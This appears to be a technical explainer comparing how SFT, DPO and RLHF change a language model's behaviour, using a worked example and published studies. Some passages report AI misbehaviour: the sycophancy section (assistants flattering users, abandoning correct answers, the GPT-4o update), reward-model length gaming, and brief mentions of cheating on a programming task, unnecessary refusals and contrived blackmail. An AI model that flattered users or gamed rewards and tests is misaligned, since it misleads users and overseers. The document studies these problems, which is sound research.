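For DPO, let the label be "A preferred to B", with β = 1 and the starting policy as the reference model. The weights are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels the terms for C, so A's logit rises by 0.5, B's falls by 0.5 and C's doesn't change. The unscaled values are 0.330, 0.303 and 0.300. Dividing by their sum, 0.933, gives new probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

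C's probability has risen, although C appears in no label. Lowering B's logit freed 0.197 of probability, while raising A's took up only 0.130, because B was more probable to begin with. Rescaling shared the difference among all three answers. If A had started at 0.50 and B at 0.20, the same step would have lowered C to 0.24. C's movement depends on the starting probabilities of A and B and does not reflect whether C is a good answer. The movement can also reverse, as it does here when the factor s drops to 0.27 for the second step and 0.18 for the third, after which C is back at 0.30.

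For RLHF, let the reward model score the answers 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The policy's average reward is 0.20 × 1.0 + 0.50 × 0.2 − 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the advantages are 0.85, 0.05 and −0.65. Averaged over everything the policy might sample, the step changes each logit by the answer's probability times its advantage:

- A: 0.20 × 0.85 = +0.170
- B: 0.50 × 0.05 = +0.025
- C: 0.30 × −0.65 = −0.195

The unscaled values are 0.237, 0.513 and 0.247, and the new probabilities are 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25. The KL penalty has no effect on this first step because the policy still matches the reference model.

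| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| SFT on A | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| DPO on "A preferred to B" | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Expected policy-gradient step | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

The policy-gradient step lowers the probability of C because the policy samples it and the reward model scores it below average. The step slightly raises the probability of B because its reward of 0.2 is slightly above average.

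The directions of these changes can be compared across methods, but their sizes cannot. SFT moved A furthest, but multiplying all the rewards by ten would make the policy-gradient step ten times as long, and setting β to 0.1 would make this DPO step a tenth as long. Developers also choose a separate learning rate for each method.

### What a single sample does

In a real run, the policy samples answers, and each sample gives a different step. With one sample and the same advantages, the results would be:

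| Answer sampled | Chance | A afterwards | B afterwards | C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

Half the time the policy samples B, and the update changes almost nothing because B's advantage is close to zero. When the policy samples C, most of the probability that C loses goes to B, the most likely alternative, even though A has the higher reward. C's low reward doesn't indicate which other answer is better.

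Larger batches bring the RLHF step closer to its expected value. SFT and DPO train on fixed answers, so they avoid the noise from sampling, but their updates still vary with the examples in each batch.

### The optimum for these rewards

The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. With β = 1 the unscaled values are:

- A: 0.20 × e^1.0 = 0.544
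- B: 0.50 × e^0.2 = 0.611
- C: 0.30 × e^−0.5 = 0.182

They add up to 1.336, so the best policy gives A 0.41, B 0.46 and C 0.14. B keeps a small lead over A because it started with two and a half times A's probability. Subtracting each answer's log-ratio from its reward now gives 0.29 for all three, so every advantage is zero and so is the expected update.

The same policy also minimises the DPO loss. The rewards of A and B differ by 0.8, so under the Bradley–Terry model about 69% of labellers prefer A. With labels in that proportion, the DPO loss is lowest when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 0.8. The policy's log-ratios are 0.71 for A and −0.09 for B, which differ by 0.8.

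But this condition fixes only the ratio of A to B, at 0.89. Any probability for C is compatible with it, as these three policies show:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the rewards | 0.407 | 0.457 | 0.136 |
| Where DPO steps on the three logits end | 0.320 | 0.359 | 0.321 |
| Another policy with the same ratio | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.900 |

All three have the lowest possible DPO loss. DPO training from the starting policy ends at the second, because its steps never change C's logit. RLHF reaches the first if its reward model scores C correctly. If no comparison included C, that score is a guess, and the result depends on how well the reward model generalises. Adding comparisons of A with C, in which about 82% of labellers preferred A, would also determine C's share under DPO.

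*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker case. The reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three answers, and the only label prefers the first to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, although it gives the third answer 90% of the time and the reference model never gives it. In RLHF, the KL penalty rules this policy out. Xu and colleagues use the case in a proof that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find every policy that does so.

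The zero in the reference model makes the example artificial, since language models normally give every sequence some probability, however tiny, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Training also won't necessarily reach every policy that minimises the loss. With a separate logit for each answer, DPO would leave the third answer at zero, but in a real model shared parameters can raise its probability.

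### SFT rewritten as reinforcement learning

Because the three updates have the same form, SFT can be described as reinforcement learning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the simplest description, treating SFT as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset where every demonstrated token has an advantage of 1.

Wu and colleagues use a different description, in which the answers come from the policy. The policy writes A only 20% of the time, whereas SFT trains on A every time. To make up the difference, each sampled A needs a reward of 1/0.20 = 5, and B and C need a reward of 0:

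∇log π(A) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)], with r(A) = 1/π(A) and r(B) = r(C) = 0

The average reward is 0.20 × 5 = 1, so the advantages are +4, −1 and −1. Multiplying them by the probabilities gives 0.80, −0.50 and −0.30, the same logit changes as in SFT. B and C have the same advantage because a demonstration shows only that they are not A.

Wu and colleagues trace SFT's weak generalisation to the factor 1/π, which grows without limit as the demonstrated answer becomes less likely. DFT therefore uses a multiplier that cancels this factor, leaving a reward of 1 for any demonstrated answer, similar to the reward from a program that marks answers correct. For A, DFT's step has the same direction as SFT's but a fifth of the length.

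SFT trains on the demonstration directly, with a weight of 1 each time. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* says the factor 1/π gives the update unbounded variance as the probability approaches zero, and *GFT* (2026) calls SFT a degenerate kind of reinforcement learning with very sparse rewards and high variance. Their descriptions fit a different procedure, in which the trainer samples from the policy and waits for the demonstration to appear. With a probability of 0.001, that trainer would get a reward of 1,000 about once in 1,000 samples. Li, He and colleagues show mathematically that the chance of sampling the answer cancels the factor 1/π, so the gradient on the logits stays bounded. In the example, the push on A's logit can never exceed 1.

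Wu's practical point still holds despite this objection. SFT gives unlikely answers more weight than a reward of 1 for a correct answer would. Whether that is a fault depends on the task, as DFT's failures outside maths and coding showed.

Li, He and colleagues also point out that the rewriting makes the gradients equal, but not the objectives. In the example, the expected reward is 1 for every policy, so there is nothing to maximise. If A's probability rises to 0.46, its reward falls to 2.2, and the product is still 1. The gradients match only if the code treats the reward as a constant during each step and then recalculates it for the next one.

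The difference matters when demonstrations disagree. Suppose 60% of them give A and 40% give B. The implied rewards are 0.60/0.20 = 3 for A and 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 for B. As training brings the policy towards those proportions, both rewards approach 1 and the update shrinks towards zero. With fixed rewards of 3 and 0.8 and no KL penalty, reinforcement learning would keep raising A's probability until it was nearly 1.

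The third limit is that, when the identity is applied token by token, the policy can notionally sample the next token, but the tokens before it still come from the demonstration. Rewriting the gradient therefore does not reduce SFT's compounding errors.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the comparison to criticise a different feature of SFT. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each reward, while SFT subtracts nothing, so every demonstration has the same advantage, however well the model already answers the question. The paper proposes subtracting the model's current success rate on the question, so that a demonstration would get a weight of 0.1 if the model already answers correctly 90% of the time, and 0.9 if it does so 10% of the time. In reinforcement learning, subtracting such a baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update, but with fixed demonstrations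 it shifts the expected update towards the questions the model gets wrong.

### The unified policy gradient estimator

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, extend the comparison to a family of algorithms. Their unified policy gradient estimator is a product of four parts:

M × (1/q) × Â × ∇π

M is a mask that removes some gradients, as PPO's clipping does. Â is the advantage, and ∇π is the gradient of the answer's probability. The paper writes the denominator q as π_ref, but it isn't the frozen reference model of DPO and RLHF. It is usually whichever policy the algorithm treats as the source of the answers. Since ∇π equals π ∇log π, the weight on the gradient of the log-probability is M × Â × π/q:

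| Algorithm | Denominator q | Advantage Â | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Current policy | 1 | 1 |
| PPO | Policy that wrote the batch | From the value network | Probability ratio × advantage, or 0 if clipped |
| GRPO | Policy that wrote the batch | From the group's scores | Probability ratio × advantage, or 0 if clipped |
| Reinforcement learning on demonstrations | 1 | From the group's scores | Probability × advantage |

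The formula separates design choices that an algorithm's name groups together. With an advantage of 1, the last row weights each demonstrated token by its probability, which makes it the same as DFT. Lv and colleagues discuss each choice as a trade-off between bias (systematic error in the update's direction) and variance (how much the update changes from batch to batch). Their comparison leaves out DPO, whose weights depend on both answers in a pair and on the frozen reference model.

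They derive the estimator from one objective:

E[r(x, y)] − μ KL(π_demo ‖ π)

π_demo is the distribution of the demonstrations, and μ sets how much they count. The gradient of the first term is the policy gradient, and the gradient of the second is μ times the SFT update. Lv and colleagues conclude that the two methods optimise a common objective "without intrinsic conflict". The objective is a sum, however, and each method on its own optimises one part of it. In the three-answer example with μ = 1, SFT changes B's logit by −0.50 and the policy gradient changes it by +0.025. Adding the two steps is legitimate, but they disagree about B, and more demonstrations of A would not settle the matter. Lv and colleagues do say that their claim needs assumptions about how well the data cover the possible answers, and that real datasets are too limited to meet them.

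Their practical proposal, hybrid post-training (HPT), chooses between the two updates for each question. The policy writes eight answers and a program checks them. In the tests on Qwen models, HPT used reinforcement learning if at least one answer was correct, and SFT on a demonstration if all eight were wrong. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same, so using SFT lets the model learn from questions where every answer is wrong. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HPT averaged 41.9% on six maths benchmarks, and switching to SFT more readily lowered that to about 39%.

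### What the shared form leaves out

The results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model show how little the common formula predicts about behaviour. The last column averages a science benchmark and a general reasoning one, neither of which resembles the training data:

| Training | Six maths benchmarks | Two other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 29.6 |
| SFT | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| GRPO with checked answers | 43.1 | 58.8 |
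| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 62.3 |

SFT and GRPO are both instances of the estimator, and they scored about the same on maths. On the other two benchmarks GRPO led by 12 points. Running SFT before GRPO removed most of that lead, even though the GRPO update rule was the same. These results come from one team. They also don't isolate the effect of the weights, because the demonstrations added outside text that GRPO never used. HPT's success is weak evidence for the theory too, since a developer could alternate two ordinary updates without deriving either from a common objective.

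The formula describes one step from one policy. A training run takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and in reinforcement learning each step changes which answers the next step trains on. Behaviour on new prompts also depends on how updating one answer changes others through shared parameters. The three-answer example has no shared parameters or new prompts, so it shows the direction in which each method changes the answers' probabilities, but not how a model trained with that method will behave on other prompts.

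## How each method changes behaviour

Few experiments isolate the effect of the update rule, because replacing SFT with reinforcement learning usually also changes the text the model trains on, and either change can alter behaviour. Most studies of generalisation and forgetting use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. RLHF instead uses a reward model built from human preferences, so the results may not carry over to it. The evidence on diversity, length, sycophancy and values comes mostly from preference data.

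### Generalisation

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that takes both images and text on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model must combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It answers with compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always states the current rule.

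SFT and PPO started from the same SFT model and used the same amount of computing. The table gives the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rule:

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

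The SFT model scored 1.3%, which suggests that it kept giving compass directions regardless of the prompt's instructions. The pattern was the same when only the pictures changed. After training on black suits, PPO raised the score on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

The paper's title overstates these results. After PPO, the model still failed 85% of the text card games under the new rule. Unlike SFT, PPO also used a checking program that gave feedback on each attempt and let the model try again, and much of the benefit seems to come from those retries. With the same amount of computation, PPO raised the new-rule score by 0.48 points with one attempt per game and by 5.99 points with ten. Every SFT demonstration followed the same rule, so the experiment doesn't show how SFT would do with more varied demonstrations.

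*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that take images as input, attributes the gap in generalisation to training data and tries to close it by filtering the SFT examples. It also cites work in which small models trained by SFT on another model's answers reasoned better than models trained by reinforcement learning (RL). SFT therefore doesn't always generalise worse than RL, although its update rule may make it more sensitive to narrow data.

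The results of reinforcement learning also depended on the starting model. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT, every run failed because the base model gave long, rambling answers that the program could not score. When they started from a model that had overfitted during SFT, PPO could not restore its performance under the new rule.

There is less evidence from preference-based rewards. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, best-of-n sampling and RLHF on summarising and following instructions. RLHF generalised better than SFT, and its advantage grew as the test prompts became less like the training prompts. This agrees with Chu's result, although the tasks were very different and the models were older and weaker.

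### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this effect in *RL's Razor*, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been post-trained. They trained the model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty.

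Learning rates and other settings affect how much a model forgets, so the team trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each reached between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. As the new skill improved, the old skills stayed almost unchanged with GRPO but declined with SFT. The decline was worst when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in the old skills.

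The proposed explanation is that a task usually has many solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a model answers the question about the sky with "blue" 50% of the time, "grey" 30% and "green" 20%, and a program accepts both "blue" and "grey". Two policies that always give an accepted answer are:

| Policy | Blue | Grey | Green | KL divergence from the starting model |
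|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original ratio of blue to grey | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Copies demonstrations that all call the sky grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |

Both policies score 100%, but the second has moved much further from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the perfect policy nearest the starting model. The proof assumes a convex family of policies, which neural networks generally don't form, so it is only a guide for language models.

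Testing whether distance predicts forgetting required many runs trained to completion, so the experiment used a small network that classifies images. The network first learned to recognise clothing and handwritten digits. It then trained on the digits alone, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. The KL divergence between the original and the trained network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

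The team also trained the small network with SFT on labels calculated to keep it as close as possible to its starting point, and it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this setting, forgetting depended on the answers the network learned to give, not on the update rule.

A further test on the chemistry questions separated two differences between SFT and reinforcement learning:

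| Method | Source of the answers | Pushes wrong answers down? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current policy | Yes | Low |
| Policy gradient on correct answers only | The current policy | No | Low |
| SFT | Fixed before training | No | High |
| SimPO | Fixed before training | Yes | High |

Forgetting depended on the source of the answers. SimPO's result suggests that DPO may also forget more than reinforcement learning when its pairs come from other models, because SimPO's wrong answers came from an outside model. But the experiment did not include DPO, whose reference model could reduce the drift.

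Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured how much its performance fell on the other tasks, as well as on a maths test and two safety tests. GRPO caused little forgetting. SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved instruction-following more than GRPO did, but caused the most forgetting. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting from SFT, but the model also learned the new task less well.

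Removing the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions, so the penalty could not explain GRPO's advantage. SFT on the starting model's own correct answers still caused substantial forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch greatly reduced it. A developer can therefore get much of the protection against forgetting from repeated rounds of rejection sampling, which take less compute than generating new answers at every step.

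SFT on the starting model's own answers causes more forgetting than the simplest version of Shenfeld's account predicts. The model's own correct answers, kept in their original proportions, form the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model, so SFT on them should cause little forgetting. A likely reason for the extra forgetting is that the training set has only a few samples per prompt, and repeated training makes the model favour those samples over its other correct answers.

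In a simulation with bell curves, Chen and colleagues also found that whether SFT or reinforcement learning better preserved old knowledge depended on whether the policy had one curve or two. SFT did better when the policy was a single curve that had to stretch or move to cover the new task. Its loss would suggest this result, because it penalises a model for missing any answer that the ideal policy would give, while reinforcement learning can settle on only some of them. When the policy had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the second and left the first almost untouched, while SFT also took probability from the first. A language model with many separate skills probably resembles the second case more, but the simulation can't establish that.

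*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with SFT, even though the model trained by reinforcement learning had the larger KL divergence from the original. This did not fit the expected link between forgetting and distance from the original model. The study used the same Qwen model as Shenfeld and similar science questions. It also identified the attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, on which the model's answers depended. About 68% of the original heads still played that role after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT.

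This doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld's rule concerns divergence on the new one. They also applied reinforcement learning after SFT rather than as an alternative to it. The study covers a single model and leaves out most of the network's other parts. Still, it suggests that a model can change its outputs considerably while keeping many of the mechanisms behind its older skills.

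All these experiments rewarded correct answers, so their results may not apply to RLHF. In InstructGPT, PPO against a reward model left reading comprehension well below the SFT model's level. A reward model can continue to give higher scores for changes in style long after the answers are correct, so the nearest high-scoring policy may be far from the starting policy.

### Diversity

In experiments by Kirk and colleagues, RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers compared with SFT, most clearly among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so a developer who stops using it gets back the SFT model's full range of answers.

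The shared objective of RLHF and DPO helps explain the narrowing, because the best policy preserves the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of two answers only if their rewards are equal. Suppose a reward model scores two equally good answers 0.1 apart. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the best policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e⁵, or about 148. With β = 0.1, the factor is only 2.7. A small β can therefore turn a slight preference, or an error in the reward model, into near-uniform answers. Real runs usually stop before reaching this optimum, so these factors indicate the direction of the change but not its size in practice.

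SFT puts no such pressure on varied demonstrations, although uniform ones can also narrow a model's answers.

Developers can counteract this narrowing in DPO through their choice of pairs. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each prompt, then paired a rare, good answer as the preferred one with a common, poor answer as the rejected one. Compared with standard training, this gave about 46% more variety in the attributes of invented characters and 75% more in stories, at similar overall quality. The narrowing after DPO therefore comes at least partly from how developers choose the pairs. These were creative tasks, however, and variety is less useful when a question has one right answer.

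### Length and style

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model in the paper's tests. The bias towards length came mainly from the reward models, which had learned from the preference data that longer answers tend to be preferred.

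DPO also trains models partly to write longer answers, even though it has no separate reward model. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) added a length penalty to the DPO loss, which improved win rates by up to 20% when the evaluation controlled for length.

The evaluation can hide this, since both human and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for this preference with a statistical model of the judge's choices. It estimates how much the difference in length contributed to each choice, then predicts the result if both answers had been equally long.

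Much of the gain can remain after correcting for length. In Pan's DPO experiments, the length-corrected score nearly tripled, so longer answers alone probably don't explain the improvement. But SFT on the chosen answers did almost as well, which suggests that most of the remaining gain came from the content and style of those answers rather than from the DPO update. The correction also covers only length, so a judge may still favour headings, lists or a confident tone.

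Common preference datasets contain many such signals. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) found that most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, differ mainly in verbosity, tone or writing style. RLHF and DPO would both learn these differences, even if the labellers meant to reward something else.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five leading assistants of the time. For example, the assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and they often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

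"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human preferences contribute to sycophancy. It used a language model to record whether each answer in Anthropic's comparison data had features such as truthfulness, good writing or agreement with the user's views, then tested which features predicted the labellers' choices. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors. In a separate test, people and reward models both sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

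In one experiment, optimising answers against a reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and SFT probably also contribute. A model trained with DPO on the same comparisons would get the same signal in favour of agreement, but the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would be as strong.

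On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

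OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer at that moment, and people often like being agreed with.

OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the ratings' exact contribution to the problem is unknown. Its explanation concerns the reward, not the reinforcement-learning algorithm, so a team that used the same ratings to choose SFT answers or DPO pairs would risk the same bias.

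### Values and refusals

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the opinions that models express during training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and two of the researchers agreed with 92% of a sample of its labels. They measured a change in values as the change in the average probability of each stance.

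The experiments began with SFT on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using two public datasets. WildChat contains conversations between people and ChatGPT. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by an earlier OpenAI model.

Training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca barely increased neutral answers but raised support for immigration by 0.15. The models were picking up the stance of the data, although neither dataset was built to teach political opinions. In WildChat, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral answers, 62% resembled refusals.

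The researchers then ran PPO, DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift". Their own figures are less clear-cut. After training on UltraFeedback, the probability of a supporting answer had changed as follows:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
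| Action on climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Most of these changes are smaller than the 0.38 from SFT on WildChat. But SimPO raised support for immigration by more than SFT on Alpaca did, and a shift of 0.27 is not minimal. The results support the weaker claim that SFT usually has the larger effect.

One reason is that the two answers in a pair from these datasets usually take nearly the same stance, which leaves preference training little to learn from. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained once with the supporting answers as chosen, and once with the labels reversed. The next table shows how much the probability of the chosen stance changed in the Llama model that had trained on WildChat:

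| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

DPO could therefore overturn the stance set by SFT when the preference pairs provided a clear signal to do so. Bhatia and colleagues describe DPO as shifting the model only partway towards the chosen stance when it conflicts with the SFT model's, but the rise of 0.90 on abortion is close to the largest possible.

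The three methods used the same pairs, but the differences between them may not come from the update rules. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. PPO's KL penalty also held the policy back, and the stance moved further when the team reduced the penalty. These particular training runs behaved differently, but the experiment isn't enough to rank the methods.

PPO does not always preserve the SFT model's values either. When it started from models trained on Alpaca and the reward favoured opposing answers, the probability of opposing immigration rose by 0.37, compared with 0.26 under DPO. On economic policy, the probability of an opposing answer rose by 0.54 with PPO. The paper prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear which model these figures describe. If they are right for either one, the model PPO starts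 from matters a great deal. This is likely because models trained on WildChat seldom took sides, so PPO rarely sampled an opposing answer to reward, whereas DPO's pairs always included one.

Refusals follow a similar pattern. SFT can establish them, but preference training can still change them sharply, as DPO did in Razin's refusal experiment.

A much larger test also suggests that SFT accounts for much of a model's safety behaviour. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind ran only SFT on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The SFT-only and production models behaved similarly in tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team had not expected this. They published the result as an informal update and don't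 claim that it applies to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

If the SFT data includes answers from models trained with reinforcement learning, it could carry the effects of that training. The comparison shows that SFT was enough to produce these behaviours, but not where they first arose.

Removing the bad examples from SFT data may not remove a behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering SFT data for unwanted traits often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines include negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. So a developer who traces a behaviour to SFT still has to retrain the model on the filtered data and test whether the behaviour has gone.

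## DPO and RLHF trained on the same preferences

One of Raheja and Pochhi's conditions for choosing PPO is a budget for four to eight times the training cost. Researchers have to compare DPO and RLHF models trained on the same labels to find out whether reinforcement learning is worth that cost.

### The DPO paper's own tests

Rafailov and colleagues ran three tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large was given the openings of film reviews and had to write positive continuations. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, so its score was the true reward, and the team could measure how much reward each policy achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved more than PPO at every divergence. It also beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's score, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the result. Both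 methods have the same objective, which suggests that PPO optimised it poorly.

The second test used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses each token. PPO lost far more quality than DPO at higher temperatures. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

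Rafailov and colleagues also asked people to compare the two sets of Reddit summaries directly, and these people chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they did not, so the wording of the instructions changed the winner. People agreed with one another on only 65% of these comparisons.

The dialogue test did not compare DPO with RLHF, because the team found no prompt or temperature at which the public PPO model they tried beat its base model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well, which is a good result for DPO.

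### Two larger comparisons in 2024

Xu and colleagues examined whether poor settings had limited PPO's performance. When they trained a 34-billion-parameter code model with PPO in batches of 64, the share of introductory programming problems it solved within five attempts fell from 38.6% to 18.0%. Three changes raised it to 44.4%: rescaling the advantages, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. On dialogue, the same changes raised the score from a separate reward model only from 0.706 to 0.718.

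With the improved settings, they trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties. In a harder programming contest, PPO solved 22.4% of the problems. DPO solved none, and was writing meaningless code after one epoch of training. But DPO trained on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs, while a test suite checked every new program that PPO wrote. Because the two methods received such different amounts of feedback, this result doesn't show how much better PPO does than DPO when both learn from the same labels.

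Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, controlled the labels more tightly. They started both methods from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B and used identical preference data, up to 60,908 pairs from each of five datasets. PPO also took its prompts from the same dataset. The table gives the average over six categories of benchmark, on which the SFT model scored 56.8:

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
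|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. With either method, training on the best dataset gave a score 6.3 points higher than training on the worst, nine times the average gap between PPO and DPO. Some of that range comes from Chatbot Arena, which had only about 20,000 pairs and made the models less safe. Without it, the range is still 4.3 points for DPO and 4.9 for PPO.

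The differences in individual skills were larger than the small average difference. PPO led DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO models wrote out their reasoning on maths problems far more often, which may account for some of the gain in reasoning.

In the table, PPO led DPO by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, a lead as large as on any other. This result doesn't support Raheja and Pochhi, who cite the study as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. The study does support their other conclusion, that data matter more than the algorithm. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO fixed, varied the preference data and found that a small curated mixture beat larger datasets.

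### Sampling new pairs during training

DPO's loss does not require a fixed dataset. In iterated DPO, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The updated policy then generates the answers for the next round. Online DPO generates and scores new answers at every gradient step.

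On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues found that iterating DPO closed about 63% of the gap in reward score between DPO (0.611) and PPO (0.718). GPT-4 still preferred PPO to iterated DPO, by 36% to 28%. On a safety dataset, four rounds of DPO raised the share of safe answers to 99.9%, level with PPO, but the answers stayed much less helpful than PPO's. On programming problems, iterated DPO did worse than the SFT model it started from, even though the labels on its answers, which came from test cases, were almost perfect.

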